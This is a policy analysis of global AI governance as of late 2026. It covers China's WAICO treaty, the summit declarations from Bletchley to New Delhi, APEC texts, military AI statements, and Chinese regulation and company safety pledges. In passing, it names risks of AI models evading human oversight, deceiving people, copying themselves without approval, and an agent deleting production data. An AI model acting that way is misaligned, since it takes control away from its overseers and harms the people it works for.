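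It is not certain whether the treaty has taken effect. Klerk.ru, a Russian business news site, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it entered into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it has probably confused the two. Russia could not have brought the treaty into force alone, and there is no report of a third ratification, though a smaller country might have ratified without attracting attention abroad.

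Official Chinese statements in November also indicated that the organisation was still being set up. At a press conference on 3 November, an official of China's economic planning agency said the country was working to make WAICO operational, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. On 9 November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to "preparations" for setting it up. Guo promised a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and Xinhua's report of his remarks contains nothing about safety.

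On 17 July, the day after the signing, the planning agency and the foreign ministry brought the signatories together in Shanghai to discuss AI governance, industrial cooperation and how to run the new body, according to 每日新闻摘录's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). In November, representatives met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. If the treaty was not yet in force, the Council did not legally exist, so the representatives could prepare decisions at this meeting but could not take them under Article 7.

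Iran proposed a department for AI ethics within WAICO. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an Iranian science official, said some members had welcomed the idea. The proposal would create a permanent staff to work on ethics, which neither the treaty nor any of China's four declarations provides for.

Another Iranian official, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, criticised "unilateral coercive measures" at the meeting, as the 2023 Initiative had. Ghaebi blamed the American and Israeli use of AI in war for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and urged governments to counter military AI. WAICO can't work on military AI because its mandate is civilian, but the speech suggests that the subject will still come up at its meetings.

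### How much influence will China have?

Sytnik distinguishes equal votes from equal influence. Council members have equal votes, but the Secretariat will prepare much of what they vote on. A secretariat usually drafts the agenda, the budget and the first version of any guideline, and delegates from small countries with few AI specialists may have little time to propose alternatives. WAICO's staff will work in Shanghai. The treaty requires attention to regional balance when the Council chooses its chair and the organisation hires staff, but it doesn't require the chair to rotate between regions.

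Sytnik also lists China's role as depositary, but this is a smaller worry because a depositary's work is mostly clerical and international law requires it to act impartially. It is also normal for an organisation to have its headquarters in the country that proposed it. Hiring for the Secretariat will be more informative. The concern would be justified if Chinese nationals held most of the senior posts, or if officials on loan from the Chinese government did much of the drafting.

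The second doubt is about money, because the treaty sets no upper limit on the share of funds that one donor may provide, requires no public register of donations and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. For example, a Chinese cloud company could offer to pay for WAICO's training centres, which might then teach officials from 30 countries to use the company's systems. The Council could refuse the gift if it distorted WAICO's purposes, but the company could argue that the gift served them, since matching supply with demand is one of WAICO's functions.

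The Council can fill these gaps without amending the treaty. It still has to adopt financial regulations, which could limit donations and set up a register. Whether it includes these measures will be an early test of the members' independence, especially if only a few states have ratified by then.

Sytnik's third criticism, the most relevant to safety, is that the treaty doesn't provide for a permanent, independent body of scientific experts, even though WAICO intends to align technical standards. Without an equivalent of the UN's new scientific panel, members would have to ask the Secretariat or one another whether a proposed test for AI agents was any good. They would often ask China, because it has by far the most AI expertise of any founding state.

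The Council could remedy this too, since Articles 5 and 6 let it create subsidiary bodies, such as an expert committee, by its own decision. One member, Iran, has already proposed adding an ethics department. WAICO could also draw on the UN panel's reports, but it would still have to decide for itself which standard to choose.

Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, defended China in November, arguing that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries. It also presented China's quick ratification as proof of sincerity. The complaint about representation is fair, but a new organisation adds to the fragmentation unless it works closely with existing ones. Article 3 does at least call for convergence with the UN process.

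Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. He was not speaking for the UN's members, most of which have not joined WAICO.

Sytnik also gives a practical reason for having WAICO alongside the UN. The UN gives 193 countries a place to agree on principles, but it doesn't distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to use models. An organisation of willing countries could coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects. Magliveras goes further and argues that AI needs global regulation and that newcomers are stepping in because the UN has failed to provide it. WAICO's functions are well suited to organising courses and agreeing on standards, but regulating AI would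 require powers over companies that its members have not given it.

*Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Business Times, argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority, even though Western observers tend to regard its founding as a show. It would most plausibly do so through standards. According to Sytnik, China has for years promoted its own standards by proposing rules, starting technical committees, placing experts in standards bodies, and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. If WAICO recommended a Chinese standard, a ministry in a member country could copy it into a tender for a hospital system, and suppliers from other countries would then have to meet it.

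These criticisms are more persuasive because Sytnik does not oppose WAICO. Sytnik writes for Russian readers about an organisation that Russia helped to found, and thinks it could widen Moscow's options if members share in resources, standards and results. Until then, Sytnik advises Russia to treat WAICO as one channel among several. Sytnik also says that China, as the world's second-largest economy, might use the organisation to bargain with Washington instead of speaking for poorer countries.

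### Kazakhstan and Pax Silica

Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026, a month after joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua.

The WAICO agreement does not prevent Kazakhstan from also belonging to Pax Silica, the American coalition. According to Sytnik, however, the United States has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join the competing Chinese system. Sytnik stresses that this is a draft political demand and that Pax Silica has no established procedure for expelling a member on these grounds. Kazakhstan has therefore broken no formal rule, but it will probably be the first country to find out whether the United States will act on the warning.

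Washington has little reason to object to the duties of WAICO membership. Kazakhstan would have to pay a contribution, but not buy Chinese chips, adopt Chinese standards or share American technology. The American concern would be more reasonable if Kazakhstan joined joint WAICO projects that used equipment subject to US export controls. A rule against passing on that equipment would address this risk more precisely than a ban on membership.

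Kazakhstan has long tried to keep good relations with Russia, China and the West, and belonging to both AI groups fits that policy. If the United States forced it to choose, Kazakhstan could easily leave WAICO by declining to ratify the treaty, provided it had only signed it. After ratification, it would have to give a year's notice. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would also have a downside for the United States, since Kazakhstan has large mineral reserves and the group exists to make supplies more secure.

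The outcome for Kazakhstan matters to other governments. Singapore takes part in Pax Silica, the American group, and has an invitation from WAICO. The United Arab Emirates has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO. If Kazakhstan keeps both memberships without a penalty, Singapore could accept its invitation at little risk. If Washington expels Kazakhstan, joining WAICO could mean losing access to American technology, even though the treaty requires very little of its members.

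## What happens when China and Western governments agree on one text?

China accepts stronger language on catastrophic risk and human rights in joint texts than it uses in its own declarations, as it did in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 alongside the United States, Britain and the EU. The next summit text that all four backed, from New Delhi in February 2026, is mostly about access to AI and economic growth and mentions neither risks nor human rights. In July 2026, China and the United States agreed in Chengdu on two APEC statements that support open-source AI and training but leave out China's language on controllability, the United Nations and technology barriers.

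### Bletchley: catastrophic harm and human rights

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, as well as the EU. New Zealand joined a year later.

The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. None of China's four declarations describes the danger so directly.

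The text mentions human rights three times. It also welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. Development was therefore on the agenda from the start, though it takes up much less space than frontier AI.

One phrase may show Chinese influence. The declaration suggests that countries could make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances". Two weeks earlier, China's Initiative had proposed "tiered and category-based management", and Chinese texts often refer to national conditions. But the EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which also sorts AI by risk, so the wording could have come from the EU.

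The British-led declaration may also have influenced China's wording. It twice uses the phrase "for good and for all", which China later put in the title of its 2024 capacity-building plan and in the theme of the 2026 Chengdu forum.

Under the five-part test, the declaration is clearest about who should act. It assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but sets no deadline and provides no way to check compliance.

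China joined the summit's statement of shared concern, but not the statement about testing particular companies' models. A smaller group issued the latter, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023), on the summit's second day. It covers cooperation between governments and AI developers, and names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China.

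### Seoul without China

At the next summit, in May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024) as an annex to their Seoul Declaration. The Declaration supported new AI safety institutes and research sharing among them.

A larger group signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) the following day. The signatories were ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and Britain, and a representative of the EU. China did not sign this text either, though a Chinese company joined the separate safety commitments that developers made in Seoul.

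The ministerial statement is the most specific of the summit texts on severe risks. These include the risks that a model could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe. Their "ambition" to have proposals ready before the Paris summit was close to a deadline.

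China's absence doesn't prove that it objected to this content. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing two months earlier had proposed a very similar red line against self-copying AI, so the idea was not taboo in China.

Several non-Western countries signed the ministerial statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign, and Ireland's absence is unlikely to have been a protest. China may have disliked the references to international human rights law or to safety institutes, which it did not have. It may also have preferred to save its diplomatic effort for the Shanghai Declaration, which came out six weeks later.

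The Seoul text also covers development and mentions human rights twice. The ministers promised to promote AI education and said that international cooperation in research and training should include developing countries.

### Paris without the United States and Britain

China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The French government lists about 60 signatories, including India and the EU, well above the "more than 30" countries China Daily reported.

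The EU approved the statement before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. The notice classes the statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

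Most of the statement is about wider access to AI, jobs, energy use, competition and help for developing countries. It praises the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but does not repeat their warnings about catastrophic harm or weapons. It also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

The statement calls for AI that is "human rights based". China accepted that phrase, but the Action Plan it published five months later doesn't contain it. China had already agreed to such language in one earlier summit text, at UNESCO, and in its own UN resolution.

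### New Delhi with all four

China, the United States, Britain and the EU again endorsed the same declaration in New Delhi, along with other countries and international organisations, for a total of 88 endorsers (Bhavsar, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* reproduces the full text.

The declaration has seven themes, from access to AI resources to energy efficiency. The words "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in it. The section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". It adds that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, a mild phrase for dangers that two of the earlier summits had discussed at length.

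Most of the practical content consists of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments usually "take note" of these projects, which means they acknowledge that a project exists without promising to join it.

| Text | China | US | UK | EU | Severe risks | Human rights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
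| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control | Yes | Briefly |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weapons, self-copying, evading oversight | Yes | One of three themes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | None specified | Yes | A main theme |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No | The main theme |

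The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley text and not at all in the New Delhi text. China accepted the strong language of the Bletchley text in 2023, so it cannot have caused this change alone.

The hosts and the American government account for more of the change in the texts. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and each host drafted its text to match. India wanted to speak for developing countries, many of which care more about access to AI than about frontier models they do not make. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, and the American government turned against international AI rules.

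The growing number of participants probably mattered as well. Any text that 88 governments and organisations can endorse is likely to leave out whatever a few of them strongly dislike. The New Delhi text includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", which suits Beijing, Washington and New Delhi equally well, though for different reasons.

Without the earlier drafts, it isn't possible to tell whether the New Delhi text ever mentioned human rights or, if it did, who had the mention removed. China may have, but so may the United States, which had refused to sign a Paris text that included human rights. India may also have simply avoided a subject that could have kept some states from signing.

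### Two statements from Chengdu

China had more control over the setting in 2026, when it chaired APEC, but still needed the agreement of the other 20 members, including the United States.

China and Western governments produced two AI texts in Chengdu. Ministers responsible for digital policy issued the Chengdu Statement on 23 July, and an AI forum issued APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) the next day.

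| Subject | China's own declarations | The Chengdu texts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | "AI for good", "people-centred" | "For Good and for All" (the forum's theme), "human-centered" |
| Open source | Support, with few conditions | Support for projects with "strong security assurance" |
| Capacity-building | Help for the Global South | Voluntary sharing among all members |
| National differences | Sovereignty, national conditions | "different approaches" to AI policy |
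| Control | "controllable", "under human control" | Nothing |
| United Nations | "the main channel" | Nothing |
| Access to technology | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Sharing "on mutually acceptable terms" |
| Data | Security, privacy, shared datasets | Freer flow across borders |
| Economic model | No preference stated | "market-oriented and innovation-driven" |

The last three rows probably come mainly from the United States. Washington has long sought fewer restrictions on moving data between countries, and "market-oriented" implies a contrast with China's more state-led economy. Sharing technology "on mutually acceptable terms" lets a company or government refuse. The APEC ministers' text uses this phrase and also describes the sharing as voluntary. The United States could agree to that sentence without changing its export controls on chips.

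Other governments may have wanted some of this wording too. Japan, for example, has campaigned for freer data flows since 2019.

China's position on data had been more guarded. At the APEC summit in November 2025, Xi called for a "safe and orderly flow of data" (Xi, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025). "Orderly" leaves room for Chinese rules that require companies to get official approval before sending some kinds of data abroad. The Chengdu forum's statement has no such qualifier and describes cross-border data flows as "critical to AI development". China evidently wants to help write the rules, since it also announced a centre for APEC cooperation on data flows at the forum (Science and Technology Daily, *AI Cooperation Priorities Outlined for Asia-Pacific*, 2026).

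Some of the gaps in the Chengdu texts reflect APEC's membership and purpose and have little to do with Washington. APEC's members take part as "economies", which allows Taiwan and Hong Kong to participate alongside China. A passage on the sovereignty of each member would therefore be awkward for China itself. APEC also deals with trade and growth, and its leaders had already framed AI in economic terms when South Korea was chair. Their APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2025) opens with innovation, productivity and competitiveness.

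The absence of "controllable" is harder to explain this way. It is one of the words China uses most often about AI, the texts discuss security and risks, and China held the chair. Perhaps other members asked who would do the controlling, or Chinese negotiators didn't think the word was worth arguing over.

On safety, the two texts only encourage members to "consider policies that address risks" and to exchange good practice. The ministers' text is more specific about crime and expresses concern about data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI". Neither mentions testing models or people losing control of them. China and the United States had both accepted much stronger wording at Bletchley less than three years earlier.

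### The Shenzhen Outlook

The leaders' text followed on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that many had expected AI regulation to be one of China's priorities as chair. But in the 23-point text, the leaders praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its 2025 AI initiative, and did not go much further.

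The leaders encouraged members to deal with data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", according to the English wording in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. They also supported intellectual property, privacy and cross-border data flows. As in Chengdu, they described a danger from criminals, not from the AI systems themselves.

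July's version of the sentence about misuse referred to "AI and other emerging technologies", while the quoted English has "digital and emerging technologies". The change may be more than stylistic, because members were arguing about the names of technologies until the last moment. UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's delegation, the main disputes were over concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI", presumably superintelligence. The delegation warned against treating this simply as a conflict between China and the United States, and said APEC often negotiates until the end.

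China also seems to have given up "AI" in the title of a separate statement. On 16 November, the Egyptian outlet Elbalad (2026) reported that China had proposed a statement on the digital economy and AI for human well-being, which would address the risks of unsafe development. Three days later, the leaders adopted a statement on using emerging technologies for jobs and prosperity. If this was the same document, China also gave up the title's emphasis on well-being.

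Business was more receptive to Chinese-style language than governments were. Participants in the APEC business summit, held alongside the leaders' meeting, called on APEC to build a "responsible, safe, controllable" system of AI governance, according to Vedomosti's *Участники саммита АТЭС призвали создать систему управления ИИ* (2026). They put the proposal to the leaders. TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses* attributes the business text to "APEC economies", which gives the false impression that governments agreed AI must remain "controllable and reliable".

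China also decided to call the leaders' text an "Outlook" instead of a declaration, according to a Reuters source cited by UDN. The less formal title may have made agreement easier. Agreement was not certain, since APEC leaders had failed to issue any joint text in 2018. Vedomosti's *Что содержится в декларации по итогам саммита АТЭС* (2026) reports that the Outlook describes APEC cooperation as voluntary and without legal force.

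### Military AI

The general texts mostly avoid military AI, which governments discuss separately. China has become less willing to join declarations on military AI, and recently the United States has too.

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States endorsed its "call to action", along with about 60 other governments. In this short text, they called for responsible use and more discussion.

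At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. The declaration asks armed forces to test their AI, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and most EU countries but not China.

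This declaration is non-binding, but its advice on switching systems off is more practical than anything on control in China's civilian declarations. The February version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this important commitment.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
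| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Declined | Led |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Declined | Endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

The Seoul blueprint had 61 endorsements. It went further than the call to action by setting out principles for human involvement, legal reviews and testing. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the next text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command.

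China endorsed the vaguest text and declined the more detailed ones, but its refusals don't show why. It may have objected to a particular duty, to rules made outside the UN, or to a process run by American allies. The American government that refused in 2026 had become sceptical of such texts in general, so the two countries' matching answers in the last row are not evidence of a shared position.

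### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Direct talks have produced one narrow understanding. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The United States, Britain and France had already made this nuclear promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The understanding was therefore a small but real change in what China was willing to declare. The two governments included it in their accounts of the meeting but did not sign an agreement on it, and Biden left office two months later.

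The promise covers only the last step before a launch. An AI system that analyses satellite images could mistake a rocket test for an attack and report it to a president who has only a few minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, but on the basis of the machine's error. The understanding also gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

Broader talks have been less productive. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology.

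The two countries announced a new AI dialogue on 26 September 2026. By early December it had apparently produced no published agreement on testing, incidents or limits on what AI may do. Ten weeks is not long for such a negotiation, and officials can make progress in private, for example by agreeing whom to call in an emergency.

The Shenzhen summit would have been a convenient place to announce a result. Trump attended and held a three-way meeting there with Xi and Vladimir Putin. ABC Color's account of that meeting mentions the war in Ukraine and cuts to nuclear arsenals, but not AI. ABC Color also describes AI as an important point of contention between China and the United States.

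### The same words with different meanings

A joint text shows what its supporters were willing to accept in public, but not whether they understood it the same way. Two governments could read several phrases in the Chengdu texts quite differently.

China and Western governments could agree on the phrase "market-oriented" while understanding it differently. An American negotiator could see it as a criticism of state planning. Chinese officials regularly promise a "market-oriented" business environment at home, alongside state funding and Party oversight of companies, so they could accept the phrase without conceding anything. The two sides would discover their disagreement only when one of them applied the phrase to a case, such as a government subsidy for a chip factory.

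"Secure" has a similar problem. The Chengdu forum's text uses "secure" and "security" but never "safe". An American official could take these words to mean protection against hackers, while a Chinese official reading *anquan* could take the same passage to cover all of AI safety, and perhaps political content too.

Descriptions of the texts can widen the gap. The Chengdu forum's statement commends "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and encourages members to "consider" policies on risk, but Science and Technology Daily's summary says members were advised to adopt "balanced policies". A Chinese reader of the summary would think the text was more cautious than the one American officials accepted.

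Accounts of the Shenzhen Outlook differ even more. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes it as a four-year roadmap for AI governance and other subjects. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called it the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (The Standard, 2026). ABC Color found little in it on AI beyond praise for discussion. ABC Color's description is closer to the wording, which doesn't specify the steps a roadmap would need.

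The strongest evidence of real agreement would be similar action afterwards. If China and the United States both required developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, for instance, the Bletchley warning about biotechnology would have meant roughly the same thing to both. A phrase's absence from a joint text is weaker evidence of disagreement. APEC works by consensus, so any of its 21 members could have kept a phrase out, and a host may drop a proposal to leave more time for trade.

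## Have China and its companies acted on the safety pledges?

China has acted most firmly against harmful content. Companies must register chatbots that could influence public opinion, test them before launch and label what they generate. China also has guidance and research on catastrophic dangers, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, but its binding rules do not require developers to test for them. Three Chinese companies signed international safety commitments in Seoul. By December 2025, none of them had published the safety framework it had promised, while 12 of the other 17 signatories had. Four leading Western companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

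### Rules with legal force

The most important Chinese rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which China's internet regulator issued in 2023. Before launching a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a provider must register it and pass a security assessment (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 sets tests with numerical thresholds for these requirements.

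This duty is much firmer than the declarations' calls for risk testing. It is also stricter in one way than the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because a Chinese regulator reviews the service before the public can use it.

But the Chinese assessment is mainly about the content of a model's answers. A chatbot could avoid every forbidden political subject and still be very good at helping an amateur break into a computer network. The measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

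| Measure | Binding on developers? | Main risks | Does it require tests for catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Political content, discrimination, privacy | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Deepfakes and false information | No |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | No | Cyberattacks, tampering with models and other incidents | No |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | No new duties | AI risks in general | No |
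| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Yes | Harm to users, especially children | No |

Since September 2025, China has required providers to mark AI-made content with visible notices and hidden data. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that a lot of AI content on short-video platforms still had no label. It blamed inaccurate detection and high computing costs. Hidden data also tends to disappear when a platform compresses or re-edits a file.

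Regulators do enforce the rules on content. In July 2026 they announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Those totals are hard to interpret as a measure of safety because a serious fraud tool and a product with a minor breach each count as one product.

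The rules on AI companions took effect the same month. They completely ban virtual partners and family members for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The ban is far more precise than anything in the international declarations, and a regulator could check compliance by opening an app with a child's account.

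The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is much vaguer. Under its new article on AI, the state will support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. This puts the declarations' language on monitoring into Chinese law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter on government support and creates no new duties for developers.

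Chinese authorities have also reacted quickly to a risky AI agent. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. An industry body told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and shut them down when they found a risk. This was a small case of keeping AI under human control, months before the 2026 Chair's Statement called for limits on agents. But the regulators gave data security as their reason, and the restrictions applied to OpenClaw's users, not its developers.

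### The promised AI law

China still has no national law specifically on AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The justice minister had promised in the spring to speed up research on AI legislation.

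Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Companies would get transition periods and could test products under supervision in particular industries.

A law covering the whole life cycle could fill the largest gap in the current rules by applying to models before release. It could also make disclosure compulsory, whereas the declarations only call for information sharing. But standards for the whole life cycle could still deal mostly with content. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers set danger thresholds, with safety measures for each. Whether the law includes these two duties will be a much better sign of China's priorities than how soon it appears.

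There are reasons to doubt that it will. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought a loss of control was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Official concern has grown since then, as the September 2026 update to TC260's safety framework and the *Qiushi* essay show, but neither text binds companies.

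### Two sets of company promises

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. More companies, including China's MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

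China's AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, published its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces the text in English and lists 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They also include all three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul text.

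| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, later 20 | 17 at first, later 22 |
| Testing before release | Yes, by the company and outsiders | Yes, by "red-teaming experts" |
| Focus of testing | Severe risks | Reliability, reasoning and performance in fields such as health care and finance |
| Risk thresholds | Levels of severe risk that would be "intolerable" | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
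| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Not mentioned |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Not mentioned; general security for data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures, and each model's abilities and limits |
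| Outside checks | Explain what part, if any, outsiders play | "Oversight of all stakeholders" |

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concludes from shared wording that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. Both call for red-teaming, internal safety structures and openness about what models can and cannot do.

The thresholds are the most important difference. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company can't find a reliable way to prevent this. Under the Seoul text, the company should already have classed this risk as intolerable, and it must not release the model. The Chinese text requires a safety baseline, but the company could set one for the accuracy of medical answers and never consider nerve agents. Even if the model fell below that baseline, the text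 doesn't require the company to stop.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show companies that it was not overregulating AI. The Chinese text is stronger on data security and at least includes a clause on open-source models, where Chinese companies are particularly competitive. But the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, and a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

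The official *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also has a loose clause on outside checks. A signatory could comply with it by explaining that no outsider takes part in its risk assessments.

In Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other institutions presented a revised version of the Chinese commitments. Secrss (2025) includes the Chinese and English texts. The revision adds a promise to cooperate internationally and asks companies to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which could include help with weapons.

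The 2025 version also drops a useful promise in the 2024 version to research "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots. It mentions neither agents nor loss of control, and the only frontier danger it describes is misuse by people. The change is surprising because, two months later, TC260's framework put more emphasis on loss of control.

Sources disagree about who signed the revision. Zhang and colleagues write that five new companies did, while CAICT counts 22 signatories to the original commitments, the first 17 plus five more. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) treats the revision as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek's absence conspicuous. A reader commented under the article that the revision was a plan for future work that companies had no reason to sign yet. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence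 that it had turned away from the pledges.

### What Chinese developers have done

CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 safety practices in July 2025, within eight months of the original pledge. The practices included safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. This is real follow-up, but one practice per company for each of the six commitments would have made 108. CAICT also wants future testing to confirm that the disclosures are true, so for now they mostly show what companies chose to report about themselves.

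Chinese companies have been much less open about test results. In a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the evaluations. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests were thorough or whether DeepSeek changed anything because of them.

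CAICT has tested models itself, and in July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code. CAICT's test set for coding models has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses 13 attack methods.

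These tests are more relevant to frontier risk than anything in the registration rules, but CAICT anonymized most of the reported results. A hospital choosing a model could learn that two of the 15 were high risk, but often not which two, and the developers faced little public pressure to fix them.

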